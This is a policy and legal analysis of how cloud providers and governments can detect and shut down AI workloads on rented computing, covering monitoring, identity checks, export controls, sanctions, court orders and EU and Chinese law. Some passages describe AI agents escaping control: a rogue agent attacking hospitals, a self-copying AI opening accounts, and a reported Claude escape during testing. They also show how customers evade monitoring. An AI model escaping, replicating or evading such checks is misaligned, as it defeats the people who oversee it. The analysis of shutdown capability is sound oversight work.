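| Records | What a provider can learn | Did providers collect them in 2024? | How a customer could defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Give false details |
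| Type and number of machines, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have used, and a rough idea of the purpose | Yes | Very difficult |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and whether on training or inference | Yes | Change how the software runs, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of the chips and memory in each machine | A closer estimate of the type and amount of work | Some did | Change how the software runs, probably at some cost in speed |
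| The customer's code and data | Which model is running | No | Encryption and confidential computing |

**The amount of computing** is easier to establish. A provider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the time the customer had them and the share of that speed the customer probably achieved. Measurements from the chips make the estimate more accurate. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. They recommend looking at the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer can keep the total at each provider low by splitting a training run among several.

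A provider can detect training from these totals much more easily than it can detect a running copy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, which tens of thousands of H100 chips take about three months to reach. A provider that watched only for totals this large would miss the 32 H100s on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3. Each H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so the 32 would need about a century to reach the threshold.

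Providers can identify **the type of work** from patterns in chip use and network traffic, which is called workload classification. In 2024 a large training run typically kept its chips busy at a steady rate and sent little traffic to the outside world. A model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users all day. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, and one set of classifiers distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 workloads from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

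Heim and colleagues gave several reasons for caution about such results. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Many models also share the same architecture, so a provider might learn that a customer is running a large language model for many users, but not whether it is the model an authority wants to stop.

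### Responding to a notice

Suppose a government agency tells a cloud company that an AI agent is breaking into hospital networks from one of the company's internet addresses.

The company first has to match the address to an account. Cloud companies often reassign addresses, so if the notice gives the wrong hour, the company may pick the wrong customer. The name on the account may also be false, but at this stage the company doesn't need to know who is really paying, because it can find the machines from its billing records.

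The account holder may also be a reseller, which rents machines from the cloud company and rents them out to its own customers. The cloud company may not know who those customers are. It can ask the reseller and wait for an answer while the attack continues, or suspend the reseller and cut off everyone who rents through it.

Next the company can **suspend the account's credentials**, the passwords and digital keys the customer uses to give instructions. The customer then cannot start new machines or change existing ones. But a program that is already running does not need its owner to stay logged in, so the agent may continue. The customer also learns from the suspension that someone has noticed the activity.

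If the provider suspends the whole account, it may also stop services unrelated to the agent, such as a payroll system or a clinic's appointment service. Heim and colleagues describe milder measures, such as turning off only the suspicious workload or reducing its computing power while the provider investigates. They compare this to a bank holding a transaction for review. The provider can do this without identifying the model, as long as it can connect the attack to particular machines.

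The company then has to stop the machines. Many customers use software that automatically replaces a failed machine, so the company has to disable that too or a new copy may start within minutes. It also has to check other regions and any related accounts. It cannot stop copies that the customer runs on another company's cloud, and a second cloud company that has received no notice has no particular reason to look for them.

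Providers could find such customers by comparing their records. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which would let two providers identify the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. They proposed it for detecting customers who split large training runs between providers to avoid reporting. The method could also help after a suspension if the customer had used the same identity at both companies.

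The company should preserve evidence before it turns the machines off, because losing power erases their working memory. It can copy the memory and disks, but the agent keeps running during the copying. During an attack on hospitals, a company might reasonably stop the machines at once and accept the loss of evidence. Billing and network records survive either way and may be enough to trace who rented the machines.

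Last, the company has to **block re-registration**. It can refuse new accounts that use the same name, payment card or device, but a determined customer can change all of these. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the client's ultimate owner. Such checks are reasonable for a customer who wants ten thousand chips, but far too expensive to run on everyone who wants 32. An AI system that has copied itself might also open accounts of its own.

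If the match is wrong, the provider has to restore the service, but an innocent customer may already have lost business or data. Heim and colleagues say that government enforcement through providers should include a process for appeals and corrections. In an emergency, it would make sense to hear the appeal after the shutdown, but when the dispute is over a missing licence, the shutdown could usually wait until the dispute is decided.

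### Encryption and confidential computing

Cloud companies have deliberately limited what they can see, because customers don't want to reveal trade secrets to them. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) reviewed the practices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three offer encryption for stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys to themselves.

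A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on them, so someone who controls the machine could read the data at that moment. Confidential computing prevents this by using a protected area in the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator cannot access. NVIDIA's H100 has one, as do recent server processors from Intel and AMD. AWS designed its system so that staff who maintain a machine can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Google promotes its version of confidential computing specifically for AI.

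If a customer uses confidential computing, the provider cannot inspect the machine to look for a particular model. A government could require providers to build a way in, but this would weaken the protection for every customer, including hospitals and banks. Microsoft tells its customers that it does not build such backdoors. The provider can still turn the machine off, so confidential computing makes it harder to act against a particular model but no harder to act against a customer's account.

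The same hardware could also help a regulator. A trusted execution environment can issue a signed statement about the software it is running, which the customer can pass to the regulator without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought customers might use such statements to prove which data they had trained on, or that they had run a safety test. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

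A certificate that identifies a model is of limited use for a shutdown because the customer has to cooperate, and someone running a forbidden model will not volunteer one. A provider could get around this by refusing to run any AI software without proof that it is on an approved list, a possibility Heim and colleagues mention. Anyone with a new or modified model would then need approval before using it, which is a heavy burden on ordinary research. This requirement would be easier to justify for very large clusters than for a few dozen chips.

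### The Fourth Amendment problem

If Congress told American providers to search customers' machines for a dangerous model, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution might restrict those searches. It protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, and doesn't normally apply to a private company that looks through its customers' files unless the company is acting as the government's agent. Lu argues that a demanding monitoring law could make compute providers into such agents, and their searches would then have to meet constitutional standards.

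The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, and the lower courts use several. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others consider several possible grounds, including whether the government compelled the search.

The nearest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but does not require them to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting as a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because no statute compelled the scanning. The government could not rely on that reasoning if a law ordered a cloud company to scan for a model.

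Providers could reply that they have their own reasons to search. In *United States v. Bebris*, another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it monitored its platform for an independent business purpose. The big cloud providers prohibit illegal and harmful uses in their terms, so they could say they were enforcing their own rules. Lu objects that there is no public sign that the leading providers currently examine the models their customers train, and that a search that begins only when a law requires it does not look voluntary.

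A second reply is that customers agreed to the search when they accepted the provider's terms. One court found that Microsoft's terms amounted to consent to a search of a user's online folders, but another held that an internet provider's terms did not remove users' privacy in their emails. The terms of the three big clouds emphasise the customer's control over data, and none says that the provider will monitor content for the police. Lu therefore doubts that they would establish consent.

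The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a constitutional right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. His critics answer that strong encryption works more like a lock, because outsiders cannot guess or work out the key. Since 2001, the Supreme Court has given digital privacy more weight, notably in cases on mobile phones. The critics have the better case today, although the Court has not decided the question for encrypted data in the cloud.

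A law requiring providers to report how many chips a customer uses would be much easier to defend in court than one requiring them to read what is on the chips. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give a company. The Supreme Court has applied this doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, and Lu expects courts to treat computing purchases and usage logs the same way.

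The law is also unsettled on what officials may do with an automatic alert. Appeals courts have split on whether the government needs a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee had viewed. If a classifier marks a customer's workload as suspicious, investigators would be wise to get a warrant before opening the data.

These limits restrict a search through many customers for one model much more than they restrict the response to a specific attack. In the hospital example, the company can identify the machines from an address and its own billing records, then turn them off without reading their contents. Whether the government can order it to do so depends on other laws.

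### Know-your-customer rules from 2021 to 2026

Know-your-customer rules would help providers identify the people behind an account and stop them from coming back. In October 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published that month by Egan and Heim, proposed such a duty for customers using more than a certain amount of computing power. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers, and the government could require them to refuse service to some customers.

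Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on foreign use of American clouds because a provider can cut off remote access whenever circumstances change, while a chip that has left the country is beyond American control. Their scheme dealt with developing new models and left large-scale deployment for later work. It would have covered a firm training a frontier model but not someone renting a small cluster to run a finished one.

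Work on broader identity checks had begun earlier, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules to deter foreign hackers from using American clouds, and the department asked for public comments that September. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this work to AI by requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks.

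On January 29, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule combining both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. American providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duty, which would have closed one of the gaps in the hospital example. The department could also have restricted access for particular foreign persons or whole countries linked to malicious hacking. Providers with a strong programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*.

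Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that the department received 522 comments. One worry was that well-meaning developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer (KYC) checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective against large-scale abuse. The Chamber represents the companies that would have paid for the checks, but a criminal with a stolen identity can indeed pass a simple one. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, pointed out that the rule would not bind foreign providers and recommended common requirements with allies.

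Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. That removed the basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks, which came from his own 2021 order. Commerce had not finalized the rule by March 2025, when the policy database AGORA collected its copy for the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Lu still called it a draft that fall.

Since then, KYC duties have appeared in export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some exports of advanced chips to China on several conditions, including that the recipient screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

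The interim rule of November 2026 went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing in third countries. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides computing above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100 chips.

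Suppliers must ask whether a data centre has such customers. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the supplier has a warning sign to resolve, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives a stricter interpretation, in which the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau had the legal authority to do all of this without a new statute.

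The rule also covers computing that restricted companies get through intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that suppliers and data centres may now have to collect information about their customers' customers, though existing contracts often give them no right to it. If they can get it, they should be able to trace a large foreign user behind a reseller much faster.

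The rule took effect on November 19, and data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. It does little to identify other customers. For example, it does not cover an American firm that rents 32 chips to run an open-weight model, both because the firm is in the United States and because 32 chips is far below the threshold. What the provider knows about that firm will depend mostly on the checks the provider chooses to make.

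## Laws that let an authority order a hosting provider to act

A hosting provider can refuse a request to cut off a customer, but it risks fines or prosecution if it ignores a lawful order. Most of the laws that allow such orders were written to deal with problems other than AI, such as weapons exports, fraud and unsafe products. Authorities have already applied some of them to AI. Others might apply, but that is open to dispute, often because it is unclear whether a running model counts as a product, a service or information.

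| Power | Who orders whom | What they must show | Speed | Challenge | Used on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department: exporters, data centres, developers | Risk of a prohibited use or user | Same day, by letter | Appeal within Commerce; narrow court review | Yes |
| US sanctions | Treasury: anyone under US jurisdiction | Foreign target fits a declared emergency | Same day | Petition to Treasury; federal court | Yes, against an organisation using AI |
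| US injunction | Federal court: the defendant and those helping it | Likely legal violation and irreparable harm | Hours or days in an emergency | Motion to lift it; appeal | Yes, against a website |
| US seizure warrant | Judge, at prosecutors' request: whoever holds the property | Probable cause | Hours or days | Motion to return the property | Yes, against domain names |
| Order of the Federal Trade Commission | The commission: the company at fault | Unfair or deceptive practice | Months or years | Federal appeals court | Yes |
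| EU AI Act, withdrawal of a model | European Commission: the model's developer | Breach of the Act or systemic risk | Weeks or months; faster if urgent | EU courts | Not by early December 2026 |
| National orders to hosts in the EU | Court or authority: the host | Content illegal under EU or national law | Set by each order | National courts | Arguable for a running model |
| Chinese internet controls | Cyberspace regulator: service and host | Breach of content or registration rules | Can be immediate | Administrative review; court | Yes |

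### Is renting a chip an export?

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents AI chips in a Malaysian data centre. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the company sends instructions and gets results back. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to treat this, like remote use of cloud software, as a service outside the export rules, because no controlled item reached the company. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could rent chips that it was forbidden to buy.

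The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license and penalise remote access itself, according to the trade-law article *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate had not passed it by November 17, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

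BIS acted without the bill, issuing an interim rule in November 2026. The rule covers both new shipments and chips already installed in a foreign data centre. If the data centre starts renting those chips to restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs permission. Renting is still not an export in itself, but the owner of an American chip may need a licence to rent it out.

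BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and according to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that this always included a remote customer using more than half of a data centre's computing power. The National Law Review post *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that data centres in Southeast Asia were built on the opposite understanding. BIS will have some trouble defending its reading in court, given its own earlier advice and, as WilmerHale points out, its push for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

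The new rule applies based on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, so BIS could not use it to stop one dangerous model run by a German customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a data centre that misses the 90-day deadline for a licence faces "future export restrictions". BIS can act faster against one company by sending it a letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

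The rule also doesn't apply to chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. An older rule may cover some of these rentals. It requires Americans to get a licence before knowingly supporting certain military, intelligence or weapons activities abroad, even if they export nothing. In May 2025 BIS warned that such support could include providing computing power to train AI models. But the rule applies only if the provider knows about the forbidden use, and providers often don't know.

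Investigations can also be slow. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, before the government had proved anything. The investigation was still going in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

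In 2023, Heim and Egan had recommended a narrower approach, in which Commerce would bar named organisations of concern from using large amounts of cloud computing. They warned that banning whole countries would push customers towards less regulated clouds. BIS chose the broader approach, which is harder to evade by setting up a new company but affects many customers who have done nothing wrong.

A company that objects can appeal within the Commerce Department, but it has few options in court. Congress exempted export control decisions from the statute under which courts usually review federal agencies, so the company generally has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

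### The exemption for published technology

American export controls do not apply to published, unclassified software and technology. Material counts as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. This exempts most open-weight models. The January 2025 control on model weights covered only closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), and BIS has since removed it.

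Under the current rules, BIS could send Anthropic a letter about a closed model but could not order a model repository such as Hugging Face to stop foreigners from downloading a published one. If a model's licence lets people download the weights but limits redistribution, BIS could argue that the model is not "published" in the legal sense.

BIS could also narrow the exemption, as it did in 2020 for files that can be used to 3D-print a gun. Those files are now subject to export controls even when posted online. A similar rule for dangerous model weights would probably face a free-speech challenge.

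The exemption covers open-weight model files but not hardware, so a Malaysian data centre may still need a licence to rent chips to a Chinese company that can freely download the model.

### Sanctions and the exemption for informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings with foreign persons. In practice the Treasury adds a name to its sanctions list, and American companies must stop serving that person or organisation at once. To comply, a cloud company has to recognise the customer but doesn't have to find out which model the customer is running.

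The Treasury has used this power against infrastructure companies. In May 2025 it sanctioned Funnull, a Philippines-based company that bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud providers and sold them to investment scam sites. In December 2024 it had sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, for producing disinformation with generative AI. American cloud providers had none of the center's AI tools to switch off because, according to the Treasury, the center had built its own server for them to avoid being blocked by foreign hosting companies.

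A different order based on the same statute, issued in 2019, could be used against a foreign product rather than a person. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries and pose an unacceptable security risk. The department used this authority in 2024 to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The rules also cover AI, so Commerce could try to stop American clouds from running a Chinese open-weight model. This is probably the closest American law comes to an order against one model on every American host, but the authority has not been used this way before.

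An order under the 1977 act would also run into an exemption. The act does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly and in any format. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to ban American companies from providing TikTok with hosting, content delivery and network connections. Federal courts stopped the ban before it took effect, partly because it would have indirectly regulated the videos people shared on the app.

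A file of published weights could well qualify as informational material too. The argument is weaker for a hosted chatbot, because the Treasury's regulations generally protect material that already exists, and a chatbot writes its answers on request, which looks more like a service. No court has settled the point. If the distinction holds, the government could restrict access to a foreign company's chatbot but could not stop people from downloading the model behind it.

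Congress's 2024 act against TikTok expressly prohibits hosting providers from distributing, maintaining or updating an app controlled by a foreign adversary, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the act as applied to TikTok in January 2025. The president can designate other apps after public notice and a report to Congress, and the owner then has 270 days to sell. But the act covers only services where users can see content from other users, so a chatbot that holds only private conversations would probably fall outside it.

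The US Commerce Department's January 2024 draft rule on identity checks also included a power to cut foreign hackers off from American cloud services. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, and the restrictions would have expired after 365 days unless extended, according to *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024). The power might have hindered a long hacking campaign, but it would have been far too slow to stop an attack in progress.

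### Injunctions and seizure warrants

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Both the government and private companies can ask for one. If waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, a federal court can issue a temporary order, usually lasting up to 14 days, without hearing the other side. Companies have long used such orders to take over the domains and servers behind botnets.

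Microsoft has used the same approach against people who misused an AI service. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer keys to access its Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful images despite the safeguards. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. The model stayed up for legitimate customers. Microsoft could revoke the stolen keys itself and needed the court only for infrastructure it didn't control.

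A host that isn't a defendant may still have to comply with an injunction. Injunctions also bind people who know of the order and actively help the defendant break it. In 2015 a New York court applied this rule to Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, because it kept serving a copy of the banned music site Grooveshark after learning of the order. A compute provider that keeps running a forbidden model after learning of an order would be in a similar position, though a court might want evidence that it knew which machines were involved.

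Prosecutors can instead ask a judge for a **seizure warrant**. They must show probable cause that the property is evidence of a crime or is subject to forfeiture, meaning the government can take it permanently. In July 2024 the Justice Department used warrants against a Russian network of fake social media accounts that ran on AI-enhanced software. It seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X. This disrupted the network, but the operators still had the software.

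Seizing the hardware is more certain to stop a model, but it can affect other people. In 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne removed racks of servers from a data centre in Virginia. This took several unrelated websites offline, including the bookmarking service Pinboard. A cloud company can now usually copy one customer's data and stop that customer's machines without affecting other customers, so agents have less reason to seize servers if the company cooperates.

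### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has gone beyond shutdowns and made companies destroy models. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the resulting models. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order in 2022 over children's data.

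The FTC issued these orders to remedy how the companies had obtained or used data, and it did not have to show that the models were dangerous. It would need a different argument against a model that was trained on lawful data but helped people commit crimes, for example that selling the model without safeguards was an unfair practice.

The orders also went to the company at fault rather than its hosting provider. The December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closest to reaching other companies. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete its images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Under an order like this, a cloud provider would delete a customer's model at the customer's request and would not have to search for it.

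These FTC cases took months or years, and most companies settled, so courts have had little chance to rule on the limits of the FTC's power. A company that fights an administrative order can take it to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The FTC's priorities also change. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, an AI writing service, to stop offering a tool that generated customer reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. Deletion works best for a model that exists only on a few of the company's machines.

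### The European Commission's power over general-purpose models

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider, or developer, of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

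A developer that deliberately or carelessly ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

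Before the Commission fines a developer, it has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a faster procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislature had not granted.

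Developers can challenge these decisions at the Court of Justice of the EU, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. A decision stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it.

Orders under this part of the AI Act go to the model's developer because the Act defines "provider" as the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This follows European product safety law, which places the main duties on the manufacturer. The duties the Commission enforces here include documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing systemic risks. A company that rents out servers has neither the information nor the access to carry out these duties.

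The arrangement works for closed models. If the Commission told Anthropic to withdraw one, Anthropic would have to stop offering it in Europe and get AWS to do the same on Bedrock, much as it did worldwide in June. For open weights, the Commission could make the developer close its download page, but it could not recall the copies on other people's machines. The implementing regulation lets officials inspect the infrastructure that hosts a model, but only as part of an evaluation and by asking the developer for access.

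The Commission plans to open the first formal proceedings, against OpenAI and Anthropic, as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The cases would concern the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic, whose Claude model got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether any victims were based in the EU. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

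The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers questioned in October whether the Commission could act on incidents that happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That could support a fine or an order to improve safeguards. Withdrawing the model from European customers would be an odd remedy, because its developer could still test it.

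### Is a running model "content"?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online intermediaries, protects hosts from liability for information that customers store with them, as long as the hosts don't know it is illegal. Once they know, they have to remove it or disable access promptly to keep that protection. Authorities may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

Courts and national authorities can also order a host to act against specific illegal content. Under the DSA, these orders must state their legal basis and reasons, enable the host to find the content, and explain how to appeal. But the power to issue them and the definition of illegal content come from other European or national laws.

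Whether the exemption covers AI depends on which part of the system is at issue. It easily covers a file of weights on a rented disk, because the file is information that a customer has asked the host to store. The host can probably also claim the exemption for a chatbot's illegal answers, because they come from the customer's program on the customer's rented machine. The company that operates the chatbot has a much weaker claim, since its own system produced the answers.

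The running program is the hardest part to classify. The DSA counts cloud computing as an example of hosting, but it defines hosting as storing information, and inference is computation. A host could argue that an order against "content" requires it to delete a file or block a page, but not to stop a process. I doubt a court would accept this argument if the process exists to produce illegal material, because the DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful only in relation to an activity.

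Under a 2021 regulation, a national authority can order a hosting provider anywhere in the EU to remove terrorist content within one hour, the shortest deadline of any European order to a host. The regulation covers hosts that make their customers' material available to the public, so it would apply more readily to a site that distributes a chatbot's bomb-making instructions than to a company that only rents out the server.

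Authorities can also act under product safety law. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, apart from the rules on general-purpose models, using the EU's market surveillance powers, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, an authority can have content about it removed from a website or app. If that fails, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. After investigating as far as it reasonably can, an authority can also ask its counterpart in another member state to act. The counterpart must do so "without delay" unless it has one of a few listed reasons to refuse, according to the consolidated regulation published by EUR-Lex (2024).

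### China's controls on services and hosts

China regulates the service and the host together, and much of this regulation applies before a service launches. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services.

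In China, a company that discovers its AI system generating illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off users who break the law. Regulators can suspend the service if the company doesn't comply. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators can tell Chinese network companies to block it.

Chinese cloud companies are expected to know who their customers are and to act on their own initiative, whereas American ones can usually wait for an order about a specific customer. In mainland China, a hosting company may not connect a website that isn't registered with the telecommunications authorities. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to stop the spread of prohibited information when they find it or when officials tell them to.

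The regulator uses these powers widely. It reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. Companies can ask for administrative review or go to court, but neither normally suspends the order. Chinese courts are also much less independent of the government than American or European courts.

China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover a company that runs an open-weight model only for its own staff, or a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model and runs it abroad. China's advantage is mainly with public services, where it can quickly find both the operator and the host.

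### A chatbot on a rented server in Frankfurt

Suppose an unknown customer rents a server in Frankfurt and uses an open-weight model to run a chatbot site on it. The chatbot poses as a bank's help desk and persuades people to reveal their passwords. The bank has just found the site. The model's developer is in China.

The Commission's power over general-purpose models is of little use here, because the developer did not build the fake help desk and cannot switch it off. Even if the Commission made the developer withdraw the model from the European market, the copy in Frankfurt would keep running. American export controls don't help either, since the weights are published and one server is far below the threshold for rented computing.

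The quickest step is for the bank to notify the host. The notice is not an order, but if it is clear and well supported, it makes the host aware of the fraud. The host then has to act promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. Many hosts would suspend the server within hours.

If the host refuses, the first order to act on the machine will probably come from a criminal prosecutor. Fraud and data theft are crimes in Germany, and the server is evidence. A judge can order its seizure, and in urgent cases prosecutors can order it themselves, subject to a judge's review. Prosecutors don't have to know the customer's name or classify the chatbot under the AI Act. In April 2022, prosecutors in Frankfurt and the federal police seized the German servers of Hydra, a large illegal online market, and shut it down. If a rented machine shares hardware with other customers' machines, prosecutors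 would more likely have the host copy the data and stop that one machine.

The order of events changes if the chatbot gives harmless advice and breaks only a regulatory rule, such as the AI Act's requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine. No prosecutor would seize a server over this. The national authority would first look for the operator, who normally gets at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure. It could turn to the host only if it had a legal basis, and the market surveillance power over websites requires a serious risk. This chatbot hardly poses one, so it might stay online for weeks.

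In the fraud case, investigators would also want to identify the customer. The host can provide payment records and login addresses, though these may be false. Since August 2026, prosecutors have been able to demand records directly from a provider in another EU country, which must respond within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. By the time the records arrive, the customer may have rented another server and copied the weights onto it. The prosecutor would need a new order for that server, and also another government's help if it were outside the EU.

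## Pressure on providers without a formal order

Officials can also press a host to drop a customer without issuing a formal order. This pressure ranges from a polite question to a threat and has no legal force of its own. It works because most hosts reserve the right to drop customers, and a host that agrees can cut the customer off the same day.

### Why officials turn to the host

An ordinary customer brings a host little revenue, while a dispute with a regulator or senator can cost it a lot. The host therefore has little reason to fight an order in court for years, though the customer might. Crooked Timber's *State Power and the Response to Wikileaks* (2010) calls companies in this position "points of control" because a state can influence many people by dealing with a few firms.

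Hosts can also do things that officials cannot. The First Amendment limits what the US government may suppress, but it doesn't stop a private company from refusing a customer. A cloud company can cut off a customer just for breaching its terms of service, without the warrant a prosecutor would need to seize a server, and it decides for itself whether a breach has occurred.

An official might call a cloud company and ask whether it knows what a certain customer is doing. The company's lawyers would look for a term that the customer may have broken, and because the terms are broad, the lawyers would often find one. The abuse team would then suspend the account and send the customer a notice citing that term. The notice need not mention the official, so the customer may never learn of the call. The customer could ask the company to reconsider or sue it for breach of contract, but would have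 no government decision to appeal.

### WikiLeaks and Amazon

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. Attackers were flooding the site with traffic, and it had apparently moved from Sweden to Amazon's cloud to withstand them, according to Common Dreams (2010). On November 30, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by Joe Lieberman, asked Amazon for an explanation. The next morning Amazon told them it had stopped hosting the site. In the committee's statement, *Amazon Severs Ties with Wikileaks*, Lieberman called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it immediately.

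In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), Amazon denied that it had dropped WikiLeaks because of a government inquiry or the attacks. It said WikiLeaks had broken several of its terms, including one about rights to the material. It also doubted that WikiLeaks could have redacted so many documents carefully enough to protect the people named in them. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying.

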